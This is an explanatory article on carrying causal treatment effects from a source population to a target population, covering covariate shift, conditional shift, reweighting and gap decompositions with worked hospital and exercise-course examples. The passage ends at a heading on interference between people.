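# Covariate shift and conditional shift when causal effects are carried from one population to another

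## What can differ between two populations when a treatment effect is carried from one to the other?

A treatment effect is the difference a treatment makes to an outcome. Researchers usually measure it in one group of people, but doctors or officials often want to apply it to another. Suppose a hospital runs a trial and finds that a drug raises the share of surgery patients who recover within a month by 17 percentage points. A second hospital, whose patients are older on average, wants to know what effect to expect if it adopts the drug.

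The first hospital's patients are the source population, P, and the second hospital's patients are the target population, Q. Statisticians speak of "transportability" when the study population lies at least partly outside the target, as it does here, and of "generalizability" when the study population is a subset of the target (Degtiar and Rose, 2023, *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*). The drug's average effect could differ between the hospitals because the second treats a different mix of patients or because patients of the same kind respond differently there.

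### From one patient to an average

Each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(1) if she gets the drug and Y(0) if she doesn't. The drug's effect on her is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this difference, because she either gets the drug or doesn't. This obstacle is usually called "the fundamental problem of causal inference", as in the textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024). The notation also assumes that the drug comes in one version and that treating one patient does not change another's outcome.

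Averages are easier to get at. The average treatment effect (ATE) in the source is

ATE_P = E_P[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E_P[Y(1)] − E_P[Y(0)],

where E_P means the average over population P. The right-hand side never needs both outcomes for the same person. It can also conceal a lot. Hernán and Robins, in their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), imagine heart transplants for twenty members of Zeus's family. The operation would kill six who would otherwise live, save six who would otherwise die, and make no difference to the other eight. Ten die if everyone has the transplant and ten die if nobody does, so the ATE is zero.

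To estimate the two averages one needs a fair comparison. If doctors choose who gets the drug, they may give it to stronger patients, who would have recovered more often anyway. Randomisation removes this problem. Let T be 1 for patients who get the drug and 0 for the rest, and let a coin toss decide. Then

E_P[Y | T = 1] = E_P[Y(1) | T = 1] = E_P[Y(1)].

The first step holds because the outcome Y that doctors observe in a treated patient is her Y(1). The second holds because a coin toss is unrelated to anything about her. The same argument gives E_P[Y(0)] from the untreated patients, and subtracting this from E_P[Y(1)] gives the ATE. So the 17 points are, apart from sampling error, the average effect at the first hospital. But that hospital randomized only its own patients, so the argument does not apply to patients at the second hospital.

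### Conditional effects and effect modifiers

Now let X stand for the covariates, meaning characteristics that both hospitals measure before treatment, such as age. The conditional average treatment effect (CATE) is the average effect among people with covariate values x:

τ_P(x) = E_P[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x].

The coin toss works within each age group as well as overall, so comparing treated and untreated patients of the same age gives the CATE for that age. It is still an average over everyone who shares x, and some of them may do much better or worse. Averaging the CATE over the covariates of the population gives back the ATE:

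ATE_P = E_P[τ_P(X)] = Σ_x P(x) τ_P(x).

Suppose that age group is the only covariate. At the first hospital, the drug raises recovery from 50% to 70% among patients under 65, and from 30% to 35% among those aged 65 and over, so the CATEs are 20 and 5 percentage points. Four fifths of the patients are under 65, so the average treatment effect is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 17 points.

Age here is an effect modifier, a characteristic that the size of the effect varies with. In another transplant example from *Causal Inference*, the effect modifier is sex. The operation harms women and helps men by the same amount, so its average effect is zero in a population that is half women and harmful in one with more women. Hernán and Robins conclude that a treatment's average effect is generally defined only for a particular mix of effect modifiers.

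Whether a variable is an effect modifier depends on the scale used to measure the effect. If a treatment raises risk from 0.8 to 0.9 in one group and from 0.1 to 0.2 in another, the risk difference is 0.1 in both groups, but the risk ratio is about 1.1 in the first and 2 in the second. The ATE and CATE as defined above are differences, so a modifier here is any variable that changes the difference.

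A modifier also need not cause the difference in effect. Hernán and Robins describe a trial in which transplants leave the average risk of death unchanged among Greeks but double it among Romans, from 0.3 to 0.6. If the reason is that surgeons in Greece are better, then nationality is what they call a surrogate modifier, and quality of care is the causal one. This matters for transport because a surrogate may not be associated with the causal modifier in another setting. For example, a Roman who has the operation in Greece should expect a result closer to the Greek one.

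### Covariate shift and conditional shift

For present purposes, a full description of a population is the joint distribution of covariates and potential outcomes, that is, how often each combination occurs. The rules of probability allow one to write it as a product:

P(x, y(0), y(1)) = P(x) × P(y(0), y(1) | x).

The first factor describes who the patients are. The second describes what would happen to patients with characteristics x if they did or did not get the drug. The target has its own two factors, Q(x) and Q(y(0), y(1) | x). If both factors match, the populations are the same in every respect the description covers, so any difference between them must be in one or both factors.

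Covariate shift is a change in the first factor, the distribution of X. For example, 70% of the second hospital's patients might be 65 or over, compared with 20% at the first. Conditional shift, which machine learning researchers also call concept shift or Y|X shift, is a change in the second factor, the distribution of outcomes among people with the same X. It occurs if patients who are 65 or over recover at different rates at the two hospitals.

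Whether a difference between the hospitals counts as covariate shift or conditional shift depends on what they have measured. Older patients at the second hospital may fare worse only because more of them have diabetes. This difference is conditional shift if age is the only covariate in X, but covariate shift if X also includes diabetes.

Conditional shift can also leave the CATE unchanged. Older patients at the second hospital might recover 20% of the time without the drug and 25% of the time with it, compared with 30% and 35% at the first. Their outcomes have shifted, but the effect is still 5 points. Conditional shift contributes to the gap between the two ATEs only if τ_Q(x), the target's CATE, differs from τ_P(x). The gap splits into a covariate term and a conditional term, and the conditional term depends on that difference.

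"Covariate shift" has two meanings in the literature. Degtiar and Rose use it to mean that the distribution of the covariates changes. In *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, it also means that the distribution of outcomes given the covariates stays the same. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, use the term in both senses, for an assumption and for one of two components of a larger shift.

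Anyone with both hospitals' records can check whether the covariates differ, for instance by training a classifier to predict which hospital a record came from, but comparing covariates cannot show that outcomes given those covariates are the same. It is therefore safer to use "covariate shift" only for the change in X, and "covariate-shift assumption" for the claim that nothing else relevant changes.

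### Reweighting and overlap

When the covariates have shifted, one can make the source resemble the target by giving its members different weights. The right weight is the density ratio, w(x) = Q(x) / P(x), which measures how much more common the values x are in the target than in the source. For the two hospitals:

| | Under 65 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Share of source patients | 80% | 20% |
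| Share of target patients | 30% | 70% |
| Density ratio | 0.375 | 3.5 |
| CATE in the source | 20 points | 5 points |

Take a trial with 1,000 patients. The 800 younger ones count for 0.375 each, or 300 in all, and the 200 older ones count for 3.5 each, or 700 in all. The weighted trial now has the age mix of the second hospital, and its average effect is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 5 = 9.5 points. The general version is a single line, since the source shares cancel:

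E_P[w(X) τ_P(X)] = Σ_x P(x) × (Q(x) / P(x)) × τ_P(x) = E_Q[τ_P(X)].

The result is a hybrid effect that combines the CATE from the source with the covariate distribution of the target. When there are only a few groups, poststratification gives the same number by estimating each group's effect in the source and averaging these effects, weighted by each group's share of the target.

The hybrid effect equals the target's ATE if the CATE is the same in both places. If older patients at the second hospital gain 2 points from the drug instead of 5, that hospital's true ATE is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 2 = 7.4 points, but reweighting by age would still give 9.5.

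Reweighting also needs overlap, meaning that every covariate value that occurs in the target must also occur in the source. Suppose a tenth of the second hospital's patients are over 85 and the trial enrolled nobody that old. Then P(x) is zero for them, the density ratio is undefined, and the trial has no patients to reweight. A group that appears in the trial but not at the second hospital causes no problem, because it gets a weight of zero. Degtiar and Rose give the example of a cancer trial without African American patients whose results a clinic wants to use for a population that includes them. The gap matters if race modifies the effect, but not otherwise.

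Overlap becomes more problematic with many covariates. In the closing discussion of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, Shai Ben-David points out that in realistic problems the same exact point is unlikely to appear in both samples. The covariate-shift assumption by itself then barely constrains the outcomes. A single fixed rule linking covariates to outcomes could produce all ones in the first sample and all zeros in the second. Learning anything about the target also requires an assumption about the form of that rule, for example that a linear function approximates it well.

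### Where the ideas came from

Reweighting is older than the vocabulary of shift, and Jin and colleagues trace its use in causal inference back to Horvitz and Thompson's estimator of 1952. The term "covariate shift" comes from the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira's paper *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), which dealt with prediction. Shimodaira showed that when a model is too simple to capture the true relation between covariates and outcomes, the density ratio is the best weight in large samples. When the model is correct, equal weights are best, because a correct model of outcomes given X is correct at each x however common that x is. Average effects do not enjoy this protection. Someone who knew the CATE at every age exactly would still get 17 points for one hospital's age mix and 9.5 for the other's. (Shimodaira later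 recalled inventing the term to make a title for the paper. After a colleague asked at a workshop why it was called that, he judged his attempt to indicate the context a failure.)

In economics, Hotz, Imbens and Mortimer (2005), in *Predicting the efficacy of future training programs using past experiences*, asked how a government could forecast the effect of a job-training programme from experiments run elsewhere, and tested their approach on four American programmes from the 1980s. They proved that averaging the first location's CATE over the second location's covariates gives the second location's ATE under three conditions: random assignment in the first location, overlap, and no link between location and potential outcomes among people with the same covariates. In an earlier working-paper version, Hotz and colleagues urged evaluators to record earnings and personal characteristics even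 in experiments, where a randomised comparison does not need them, because they make it more credible to extend the results to other places.

### Explaining a gap and predicting an effect

The data available from the target determine what an analyst can do with these tools. In the case that Hotz and colleagues formalized, the analyst has covariates, treatments and outcomes from the source but only covariates from the target. The second hospital is in this position before it has given anyone the drug. It has no data on τ_Q(x), so its forecast of a 9.5-point effect depends on an assumption about how its own patients would respond.

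In the other case, both hospitals have run the trial. Each can estimate its own CATE, and the task is to explain why the results differ. The two tasks are about equally common in practice. Manke-Reimers, Brugger and colleagues (2025), in *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations?*, found 64 studies that carried an effect from one population to another, 20 of which applied existing methods to a practical question. Of these 20, nine had complete treatment and outcome data for the target population, nine had none, and two had some. Most of those with incomplete data aimed to extend trial results to a broader population. One used a trial of a depression treatment to estimate the treatment's six-month effect among adults with HIV in routine care.

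Studies with complete data mostly examined how much of the difference between places the measured characteristics could explain. One compared the effects of housing vouchers on mental health and substance abuse across the sites of a single American experiment. For the two hospitals, the equivalent question is how much of the fall from 17 points to 7.4 (target minus source, −9.6 points) comes from the difference in patients' ages.

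## How does the gap between two average effects split into two parts?

The average effect is 17 points in one hospital and 7.4 in the other, a gap of −9.6 points, and the hybrid effect of 9.5 points splits this gap into two parts. Going from 17 to 9.5 changes only the patients' ages, which accounts for −7.5 points. Going from 9.5 to 7.4 changes only how patients of a given age respond to the drug, which accounts for the remaining −2.1.

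The general derivation adds the hybrid effect to the gap and subtracts it again:

ATE_Q − ATE_P = E_Q[τ_Q(X)] − E_P[τ_P(X)]

= (E_Q[τ_P(X)] − E_P[τ_P(X)]) + (E_Q[τ_Q(X)] − E_Q[τ_P(X)])

= covariate term + conditional term.

The covariate term is the source's CATE averaged over the target population minus its average over the source population. The conditional term is the difference between the target's and the source's CATEs, both averaged over the target population, so it also equals E_Q[τ_Q(X) − τ_P(X)].

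The identity requires overlap, since τ_P(x) must exist for everyone in the target, but not the transportability assumption. In *Is it who you are or where you are?*, Lu, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2021) deliberately leave that assumption out of their study of American welfare-to-work programmes, because assuming the same CATE everywhere would have settled in advance how much of the variation between sites came from the people in them.

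In the next example, the two average effects are equal. Two cities each run a randomised trial of the same exercise course and score people's mobility afterwards. The figures below are exact, with no sampling error.

| | Young | Old |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the source | 70% | 30% |
| Share of the target | 40% | 60% |
| CATE in the source | 2 points | 6 points |
| CATE in the target | 2 points | 4 points |

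The ATE is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.2 points in the source and 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2 points in the target. The hybrid effect is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 6 = 4.4 points. The covariate term is therefore 4.4 − 3.2 = +1.2, and the conditional term is 3.2 − 4.4 = −1.2. The target has a larger share of old people, who gain more from the course, but its old people gain less than those in the source.

### When a shift in covariates matters

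The covariate term can also be written as a covariance. Reweighting the source gives the hybrid effect, so E_Q[τ_P(X)] = E_P[w(X) τ_P(X)]. The density ratio averages to 1 over the source, because Σ_x P(x) × Q(x)/P(x) = Σ_x Q(x) = 1. One can therefore multiply the source's ATE by E_P[w(X)] without changing it:

covariate term = E_P[w(X) τ_P(X)] − E_P[w(X)] E_P[τ_P(X)] = Cov_P(w(X), τ_P(X)).

In the example, w is 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, for the young and 0.6/0.3 = 2 for the old. The average of w × τ_P over the source is 4.4, and subtracting 1 × 3.2 leaves 1.2 again.

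A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation. The covariate term is therefore large only if the density ratio varies a lot, the effect varies a lot, and the two vary together. Here the standard deviations are about 0.65 and 1.83, and the correlation is 1. When the covariate has just two values, the correlation must be 1 or −1. Degtiar and Rose list the same three factors for a study that enrols an unrepresentative part of its target population: variation in the chance of enrolling, variation in the effect, and a correlation between them.

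If the course gave everyone in the source 2 points, the covariate term would be zero even if the target had no young people. With two groups, the term is the change in the share of old people times the difference between the groups' effects, 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so it is zero when either factor is zero. *Using Auxiliary Data to Boost Precision in the Analysis of A/B Tests* (2023), which concerns experiments on an online learning platform, gives these as the two conditions under which an experiment's participants can represent a whole population. Either the participants have the same mix as the population, or the effect does not vary with the characteristic in question.

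With more than two groups, the term can also vanish because changes in the mix offset each other. Suppose a source has equal numbers of young, middle-aged and old people, who gain 2, 4 and 6 points, while half the target is young and half is old. The age mixes are very different, but the source's CATE averages 4 points under both, because the target's extra young people lower the average as much as its extra old people raise it.

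A covariate can also predict the outcome strongly and add nothing to the gap between the average effects. If old people score 20 points lower than young people with or without the course, a city with more old people has a lower average score. But the 20 points cancel in Y(1) − Y(0), so they don't change the average effect. A long list of differences between two populations is therefore weak evidence that their ATEs differ. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler note that the covariate term reflects both the size of the shift and the variation in the effect, and they divide out the variation to measure the shift alone.

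### Terms that cancel

The course works differently in the two cities, although a comparison of their ATEs alone would not show this because the ATEs are equal. An old person in the target can expect 4 points, not the 6 that the source's trial suggests. The ATEs would no longer be equal if the age mix of either city changed.

Drug regulators face a version of this problem. When a trial runs in several countries, agencies such as those of Japan and China often ask for evidence that the drug works in their own region. A common check is whether the region's ATE is at least some fraction, such as half, of the ATE elsewhere. Qing, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Assessment of Regional Treatment Effect for Multi-Regional Clinical Trials*, point out that a difference in CATEs and a difference in covariates can cancel out, leaving the ATEs equal. They propose a second step that compares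 the CATEs, but only for regions that fail the usual check. The two cities would pass that check with a ratio of 1, so the procedure would report consistency without comparing their CATEs.

Differences can also cancel within the conditional term. Suppose the target's young people gained 5 points instead of 2, and its old people still gained 4. The differences from the source's CATE would be +3 and −2, which average to 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 0 over the target. The transportability assumption makes the conditional term zero, but the term can also be zero when the assumption fails, as it would here for both age groups.

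Reporting the covariate term as a percentage of the gap also works badly when the two terms have opposite signs. In the original example the gap is zero, so the percentage is undefined. If the target's old people gained 4.2 points instead of 4, the gap would be +0.12, and the covariate term would be 1,000% of it and the conditional term −900%. If they gained 3.9 points, the gap would be −0.06 and the covariate term would be −2,000% of it. Yet the covariate term is +1.2 in both cases, and the conditional term changes only from −1.08 to −1.26. Real estimates of a small gap can easily be off by this much, so it is better to report both terms in the units of the outcome.

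### Kitagawa, Oaxaca and Blinder

The split is much older than its use on treatment effects. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published *Components of a Difference between Two Rates*. Her method can show, for example, how much of the difference between two places' death rates comes from differences in their age distributions. It needs only the death rate and population share of each age group in each place. Replacing each age group's death rate with its CATE splits the gap between two ATEs in the same way.

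Economists came to the same idea through regression. In 1973 Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder published separate papers on differences in wages, Oaxaca's on the wages of men and women. For groups A and B, suppose that the average wage at years of schooling x is a_A + b_A x in one and a_B + b_B x in the other, and write m_A and m_B for average schooling. Then

wage gap = b_B (m_A − m_B) + [(a_A − a_B) + (b_A − b_B) m_A].

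The first part is the pay gap that the difference in schooling would produce if both groups were paid for schooling at group B's rate. Economists call this the "explained" or "composition" component, and they call the rest the "unexplained" or "structure" component. The gap between the two cities' average effects splits the same way. If X is 1 for old people and 0 for young, the source's CATE is 2 + 4X and the target's is 2 + 2X. The share of old people is 0.3 in the source and 0.6 in the target, so the covariate term is 4 × (0.6 − 0.3) = +1.2 and the conditional term is (2 − 4) × 0.6 = −1.2.

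Many recent papers use the label "Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder". In *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa*, Oaxaca and Sierminska (2023) object that this label merges two methods that coincide only in special circumstances. Kitagawa's method applies to rates and uses covariates that sort people into categories. A linear regression reproduces it exactly if the outcome is binary and the covariates are indicators for those categories, so they regard Kitagawa's method as a special case of the later Oaxaca–Blinder method.

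The algebra is much the same for average effects as for average outcomes. *Group-Level Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Difference-in-Differences* (Bearth, van 't Hoff and Johansen, 2026) applies the split to groups within one study. In its illustration, the treatment effect is 8 points for highly educated women and 5 for highly educated men, and 4 points for less educated women and 3 for less educated men. Three quarters of the treated women are highly educated, compared with a quarter of the treated men. The average effect is 3.5 points larger for women. If half of each group were highly educated, the gap would be 2 points, so the difference in education accounts for the other 1.5.

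### Reversing the order

The derivation at the start of this section changed the covariates first and the responses afterwards. One can just as well change the responses first, by adding and subtracting the target's CATE averaged over the source's covariates, E_P[τ_Q(X)]:

ATE_Q − ATE_P = (E_Q[τ_Q(X)] − E_P[τ_Q(X)]) + E_P[τ_Q(X) − τ_P(X)].

For the cities, this new hybrid is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.6 points. The part due to covariates is now 3.2 − 2.6 = +0.6, and the part due to responses is 2.6 − 3.2 = −0.6. Both parts are half their previous size, although the data are the same.

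The two versions measure different things. Holding τ_P fixed shows how the source's average effect would change if it had the target's age mix and its people responded as they do now. It would rise by 1.2 points. Holding τ_Q fixed shows how much of the target's average effect comes from having its own age mix instead of the source's. This is only 0.6 points, because old people gain less in the target, so having more of them adds less to the average.

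Two papers with overlapping authors make different choices. Jin, Guo and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Diagnosing the role of observable distribution shift in scientific replications*, compare original experiments with later attempts to repeat them. They reweight the replication until its participants resemble those of the original. If the original is the source and the replication is the target, this holds τ_Q fixed. They do this because they want to know whether a replication with people like the original participants would have reproduced the finding. Their choice also suits cases in which the replication includes every kind of person in the original, but the original lacks some kinds found in the replication. They also write their gaps as original minus replication, and separate out sampling error and mediators, which are variables through which the treatment acts.

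Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler hold τ_P fixed because they want to carry a result to a place where nobody has observed the outcomes. They say the 2023 paper uses the same decomposition, which is correct if one relabels the replication as the source. A reader who compared the "covariate shift" terms in the two papers without relabelling would be comparing +1.2 with +0.6.

The order can change the sign of the covariate term as well as its size. Suppose the course raised scores in the target by 1 point for old people and 2 points for young people. A larger share of old people would then raise the average effect under the source's CATE but lower it under the target's. The covariate term would be 0.3 × (6 − 2) = +1.2 with the source's CATE and 0.3 × (1 − 2) = −0.3 with the target's.

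Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, looked for such reversals in real data on average outcomes. They formed 139 subsets from the records of 3,429 intensive-care patients and split the difference in death rates between men and women in each. Among patients with a moderately raised heart rate, the death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. The men's condition on admission added 2.1 points to their death rate when the calculation used the relation between risk factors and death found among women. It subtracted 0.7 points when the calculation used the relation found among men, although the second figure was not distinguishable from zero.

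With linear regression, at least one of the two components changed sign in 27 of the 139 subsets. With TabPFN, a large pretrained model for tabular data, this happened in 76. Most of these reversals could have been noise, since only 2 of the 27 and 19 of the 76 were significant at the 5% level, and the subsets all came from the same patients. Quintero and colleagues also proved that reversals can occur without sampling error. In their linear setting, the explained component changes sign for half of all possible combinations of slopes. Real slopes vary less, because something that endangers men usually endangers women too, and the explained component reversed in only 11 of the 139 subsets under linear regression. Quintero and colleagues recommend that analysts always report both orders.

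### The interaction term

The two orders differ because the covariates and the responses change together. A three-part version sets this joint change apart:

ATE_Q − ATE_P = Σ_x [Q(x) − P(x)] τ_P(x) + Σ_x P(x) [τ_Q(x) − τ_P(x)] + Σ_x [Q(x) − P(x)] [τ_Q(x) − τ_P(x)].

For the cities, changing only the age mix contributes +1.2 points, changing only the responses contributes −0.6, and the interaction contributes −0.6. The target's share of old people is 30 percentage points larger, and its old people gain 2 points less, so the interaction is 0.3 × (−2) = −0.6. The original order includes this amount in the conditional term, and the reverse order includes it in the covariate term. If the CATEs differed by the same number of points at every age, the interaction would be zero and the order would not matter.

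Kitagawa proposed a three-part decomposition in 1955, with the interaction as the third part, and the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) presents the Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition in that form. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) defends the three-part form by analogy with instant coffee, which requires both powder and water. A two-part scheme credits the pleasure of drinking the coffee to whichever ingredient went into the cup last. Keeping the interaction separate avoids having to decide which came last.

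The three-part version still requires choosing which population to measure changes from. The version above measures them from the source. If we measure them from the target instead, and still write the gap as target minus source, the parts are +0.6 for covariates, −1.2 for responses and +0.6 for the interaction, which has changed sign.

One can also average the two orders, as Kitagawa's two-part method did, which here gives +0.9 and −0.9. Koh (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups*, shows that this average is also the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that credits each player with its average contribution over every order in which players could join. The parts always add up to the gap, and swapping the populations only reverses their signs.

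| | Covariates | Responses | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source's CATE held fixed | +1.2 | −1.2 | – |
| Target's CATE held fixed | +0.6 | −0.6 | – |
| Three parts, measured from the source | +1.2 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Three parts, measured from the target | +0.6 | −1.2 | +0.6 |
| Average of the two orders | +0.9 | −0.9 | – |

Quintero and colleagues object that averaging the two orders can hide a disagreement between them. Where the orders gave +1.2 and −0.3, the average is +0.45, which looks like a modest positive contribution under both orders. They are equally doubtful about using a third group as a neutral reference, since there are many ways to combine two groups and no general reason to prefer one.

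Bearth and colleagues take the opposite view, and compare groups over the combined covariates of all treated people. They argue that this is the natural reference for asking whether a treatment works differently for men and women as such. This reference treats the groups symmetrically, but it depends on how many people each group contributes. If the two cities contributed equally, 45% of the combined population would be old and the conditional term would be 0.45 × (−2) = −0.9. If the source contributed three times as many people as the target, the share would be 37.5% and the term −0.75. This dependence makes sense when the combined population is of interest in itself, but less so when the group sizes only reflect the budgets of two trials.

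Causal order does not determine which split to use, because it leaves open which population to start from. People have their ages before they respond to a course, and *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) describes a method that changes causes before their effects. Going from source to target, this changes the age mix first and gives +1.2 and −1.2. One can also go from target to source, changing the age mix first while people still respond as they do in the target. This gives the +0.6 and −0.6 of the reverse order.

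So either order is algebraically valid, but the purpose of an analysis often determines which to use. Forecasting an effect in a place without outcome data requires τ_P, and asking whether a replication failed because of its participants calls for τ_Q. When the aim is only to describe why two completed trials differ, neither order is preferable, and reporting both takes one extra line.

### Accounting and causal explanation

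The identity holds for any covariates that satisfy overlap, including irrelevant ones, so the size of a term alone cannot establish a cause. The size also depends on which covariates X includes, as with diabetes at the second hospital. Suppose that in both cities the course gives old people 8 points if they do not have arthritis and 2 points if they do. A third of old people in the source have arthritis, and two thirds in the target, so old people gain an average of 6 points in the source and 4 in the target, as in the example. Once X includes both age and arthritis, people with the same covariates gain the same amount in both cities, so the conditional term goes from −1.2 to zero. The covariate term also falls to zero, because the effects of the target's extra old people and extra arthritis cancel out.

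Even then, we would not know why arthritis is more common in the target population, or whether arthritis itself modifies the effect or is only a surrogate for something that does.

The −1.2 points are not an estimate of what would happen if the target's residents moved to the source, because the trials randomised the exercise course but not the city people lived in. A similar problem arose in the wage studies, where Oaxaca interpreted the part of the wage gap that came from different coefficients as a measure of discrimination. That reading holds only if men and women with the same measured characteristics don't differ in anything unmeasured that affects pay. *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions* (2025) points out that the unexplained part has the same form as a treatment effect but isn't one, because belonging to a group is not a treatment.

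Bearth and colleagues make a similar distinction for gender. A gap that remains after balancing covariates describes how effects differ between men and women. Calling it an effect of gender requires ruling out that gender works through things the covariates miss, such as occupation or work experience. They add that the description is often enough for a policy decision.

The covariate term can also be read causally if we assume that the CATE would stay the same when the age mix changed. On that reading, the target's average effect would fall from 3.2 points to 2.6 if it enrolled younger people until its age mix matched the source's. But the CATE might change, because a class with fewer old people might move faster and suit the remaining ones less well, or because the new recruits might differ from the young people already enrolled.

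Causal versions of these decompositions require further assumptions. *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017) presents several such versions as separate propositions. The method described as background in *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) divides a change in an average among causal mechanisms, assuming that a diagram of which variables affect which is correct.

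In practice, the explanation often comes from outside the decomposition. Qing and colleagues describe PLATO, a large international trial in which ticagrelor prevented more cardiovascular events than clopidogrel overall but appeared to do worse in North America. A planned comparison of regions revealed the discrepancy but did not explain it. Analysts later noticed that North American patients had been taking higher doses of aspirin. This was only a possible explanation, and the uncertainty contributed to a significant delay in ticagrelor's approval in the United States.

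## Why would people with the same measured characteristics respond differently?

If aspirin doses explain PLATO's result in North America, then the CATE given age and diagnosis was different there even though ticagrelor acted the same way everywhere. A variable like aspirin dose is an unmeasured effect modifier when the analysis leaves it out. Asiaee, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift*, describe unmeasured effect modifiers as the most commonly discussed reason for conditional shift. Other reasons they give are that the treatment may come in different versions and that people may affect one another's outcomes. Differences in measurement can look much like conditional shift in the data.

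### Unmeasured effect modifiers

Let U be a characteristic that nobody recorded, and let τ(x, u) be the average effect among people with X = x and U = u. Suppose that this function is the same in both populations. The source's CATE averages it over everyone in the source who shares x:

τ_P(x) = ∫ τ(x, u) p(u | x) du.

The target's CATE does the same with q(u | x), the distribution of U among people with covariates x in the target. Subtracting one from the other gives

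τ_Q(x) − τ_P(x) = ∫ τ(x, u) [q(u | x) − p(u | x)] du.

Asiaee and colleagues derive this formula for the average outcome under each treatment separately, and subtracting one from the other gives the formula for the effect. The integral is zero if U has the same distribution in both places among people with the same x. It is also zero if the effect does not vary with U, because τ(x, u) then comes outside the integral and the bracket integrates to 1 − 1 = 0.

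Suppose the effect in both populations is 1 + 5U points, where U is 1 for people who have the characteristic and 0 for those who don't. People with the characteristic then gain 6 points, and people without it gain 1. At every x, 50% of people in the source and 20% of people in the target have the characteristic. The CATE is therefore 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5 points in the source and 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2 points in the target, so the conditional term is −1.5.

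The −1.5 is the product of 5, which measures how much U changes the effect, and −0.3, the difference in how common U is. Asiaee, Pal and Huling (2026), in *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials*, prove that the conditional term takes this form whenever the effect is linear in U:

conditional term = E_Q[β(X) × (E_Q[U | X] − E_P[U | X])],

where β(x) is the change in the effect for each extra unit of U. They call the two factors moderation strength and moderator imbalance, and limits on both give bounds on the term. Linearity is no restriction when U is a yes-or-no characteristic. Otherwise it can mislead. If a drug works only above some enzyme level, for example, two populations with the same average level can still have different effects.

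*Sharp Bounds* gives the example of a blood-pressure trial that records age, sex, body mass index and initial blood pressure, but not a gene variant that affects how the body processes the drug. About 15% of trial participants carry the variant, compared with 25% of the target population. Randomisation balances carriers between the two arms of the trial, but it does not make their share match the target population's. The resulting error may be small. If the drug lowered blood pressure by 4 mmHg less in carriers, the difference of 10 percentage points in their share would change the average effect by only 0.4 mmHg.

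### The split is relative to the chosen covariates

Now suppose that both populations record U, as the two cities did with arthritis. The covariates are then X and U, and the CATE is 1 + 5u in both places, so the conditional term is zero. The covariate term is the average of 1 + 5U over the target minus its average over the source, or 2 − 3.5 = −1.5. When U was unmeasured, this term was zero because the source's CATE was 3.5 points at every x. The gap between the two ATEs is −1.5 in both cases, but measuring U moves all of it from the conditional term to the covariate term.

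In general, measuring U divides the old conditional term into two pieces:

E_Q[τ_Q(X) − τ_P(X)] = (E_Q[τ_P(X, U)] − E_Q[τ_P(X)]) + E_Q[τ_Q(X, U) − τ_P(X, U)].

The first piece is added to the covariate term, and the second is the new conditional term. Two research teams that gave the same people different questionnaires could therefore report different splits between the two terms and both be right.

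Measuring more characteristics does not always make the conditional term smaller. Suppose the target also has better instructors, who add 2 points to everyone's gain. Before anyone measures U, the conditional term is −1.5 + 2 = +0.5. After adjusting for U, the covariate term is −1.5 and the conditional term is +2, so the hybrid effect is further from the target's ATE than before.

Measuring U also helps only where there is overlap. Adding the name of the hospital to X to explain every difference would leave no overlap, because each name occurs in only one of the two populations. *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research* (Adamson, Liu and colleagues, 2026), guidance endorsed by the International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology, advises against adjusting for variables that distinguish the study from the target, such as country. An analyst can instead measure whatever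 makes the countries different, provided that it varies within the source.

### Different versions of the treatment

Treatments with the same name can differ in dose, route, frequency, accompanying care and whether patients know what they are taking. *Identification strategies for combining an experimental study with external data* (2024) mentions all of these as common problems. A trial can also change the treatment by giving patients more attention than they would get elsewhere.

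Ross, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Transporting results from a trial to an external target population*, study an example of this in opioid addiction treatment. An American trial randomised 570 patients to injections of naltrexone or to buprenorphine-naloxone. Patients have to stop using opioids for at least three days before starting naltrexone, but sometimes for only a few hours before starting buprenorphine. In the trial, 66% of patients assigned to naltrexone started it within 21 days, compared with 94% of those assigned to buprenorphine. These are high rates, and the trial paid participants for their time and gave them longer and more frequent contact with staff. In another trial, the rates were 47% and 73%.

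The average outcome among people assigned to a drug is a mixture:

E[Y(a) | x] = s_a(x) × (average if they start) + (1 − s_a(x)) × (average if they don't),

where s_a(x) is the share of people with covariates x who start drug a. A lower share in the target changes the mixture in the same way that a different distribution of U does. But starting a drug happens after assignment, so it cannot simply join the list of covariates.

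Ross and colleagues carried the trial's result to a target of 409,293 admissions to detoxification units. In the trial, assignment to naltrexone rather than buprenorphine raised the risk of relapse by 9.7 percentage points. Adjusting for covariates increased this difference to 31.0 points, assuming that similar patients in the target would start each drug as often as they did in the trial. If they started both drugs half as often, the difference would be 34.1 points. The covariate term is therefore +21.3 points and the conditional term +3.1. Both are very uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the 31.0 points runs from 0.4 to 61.5 and nobody observed how often patients in the target would have started the drugs.

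### Interference between people

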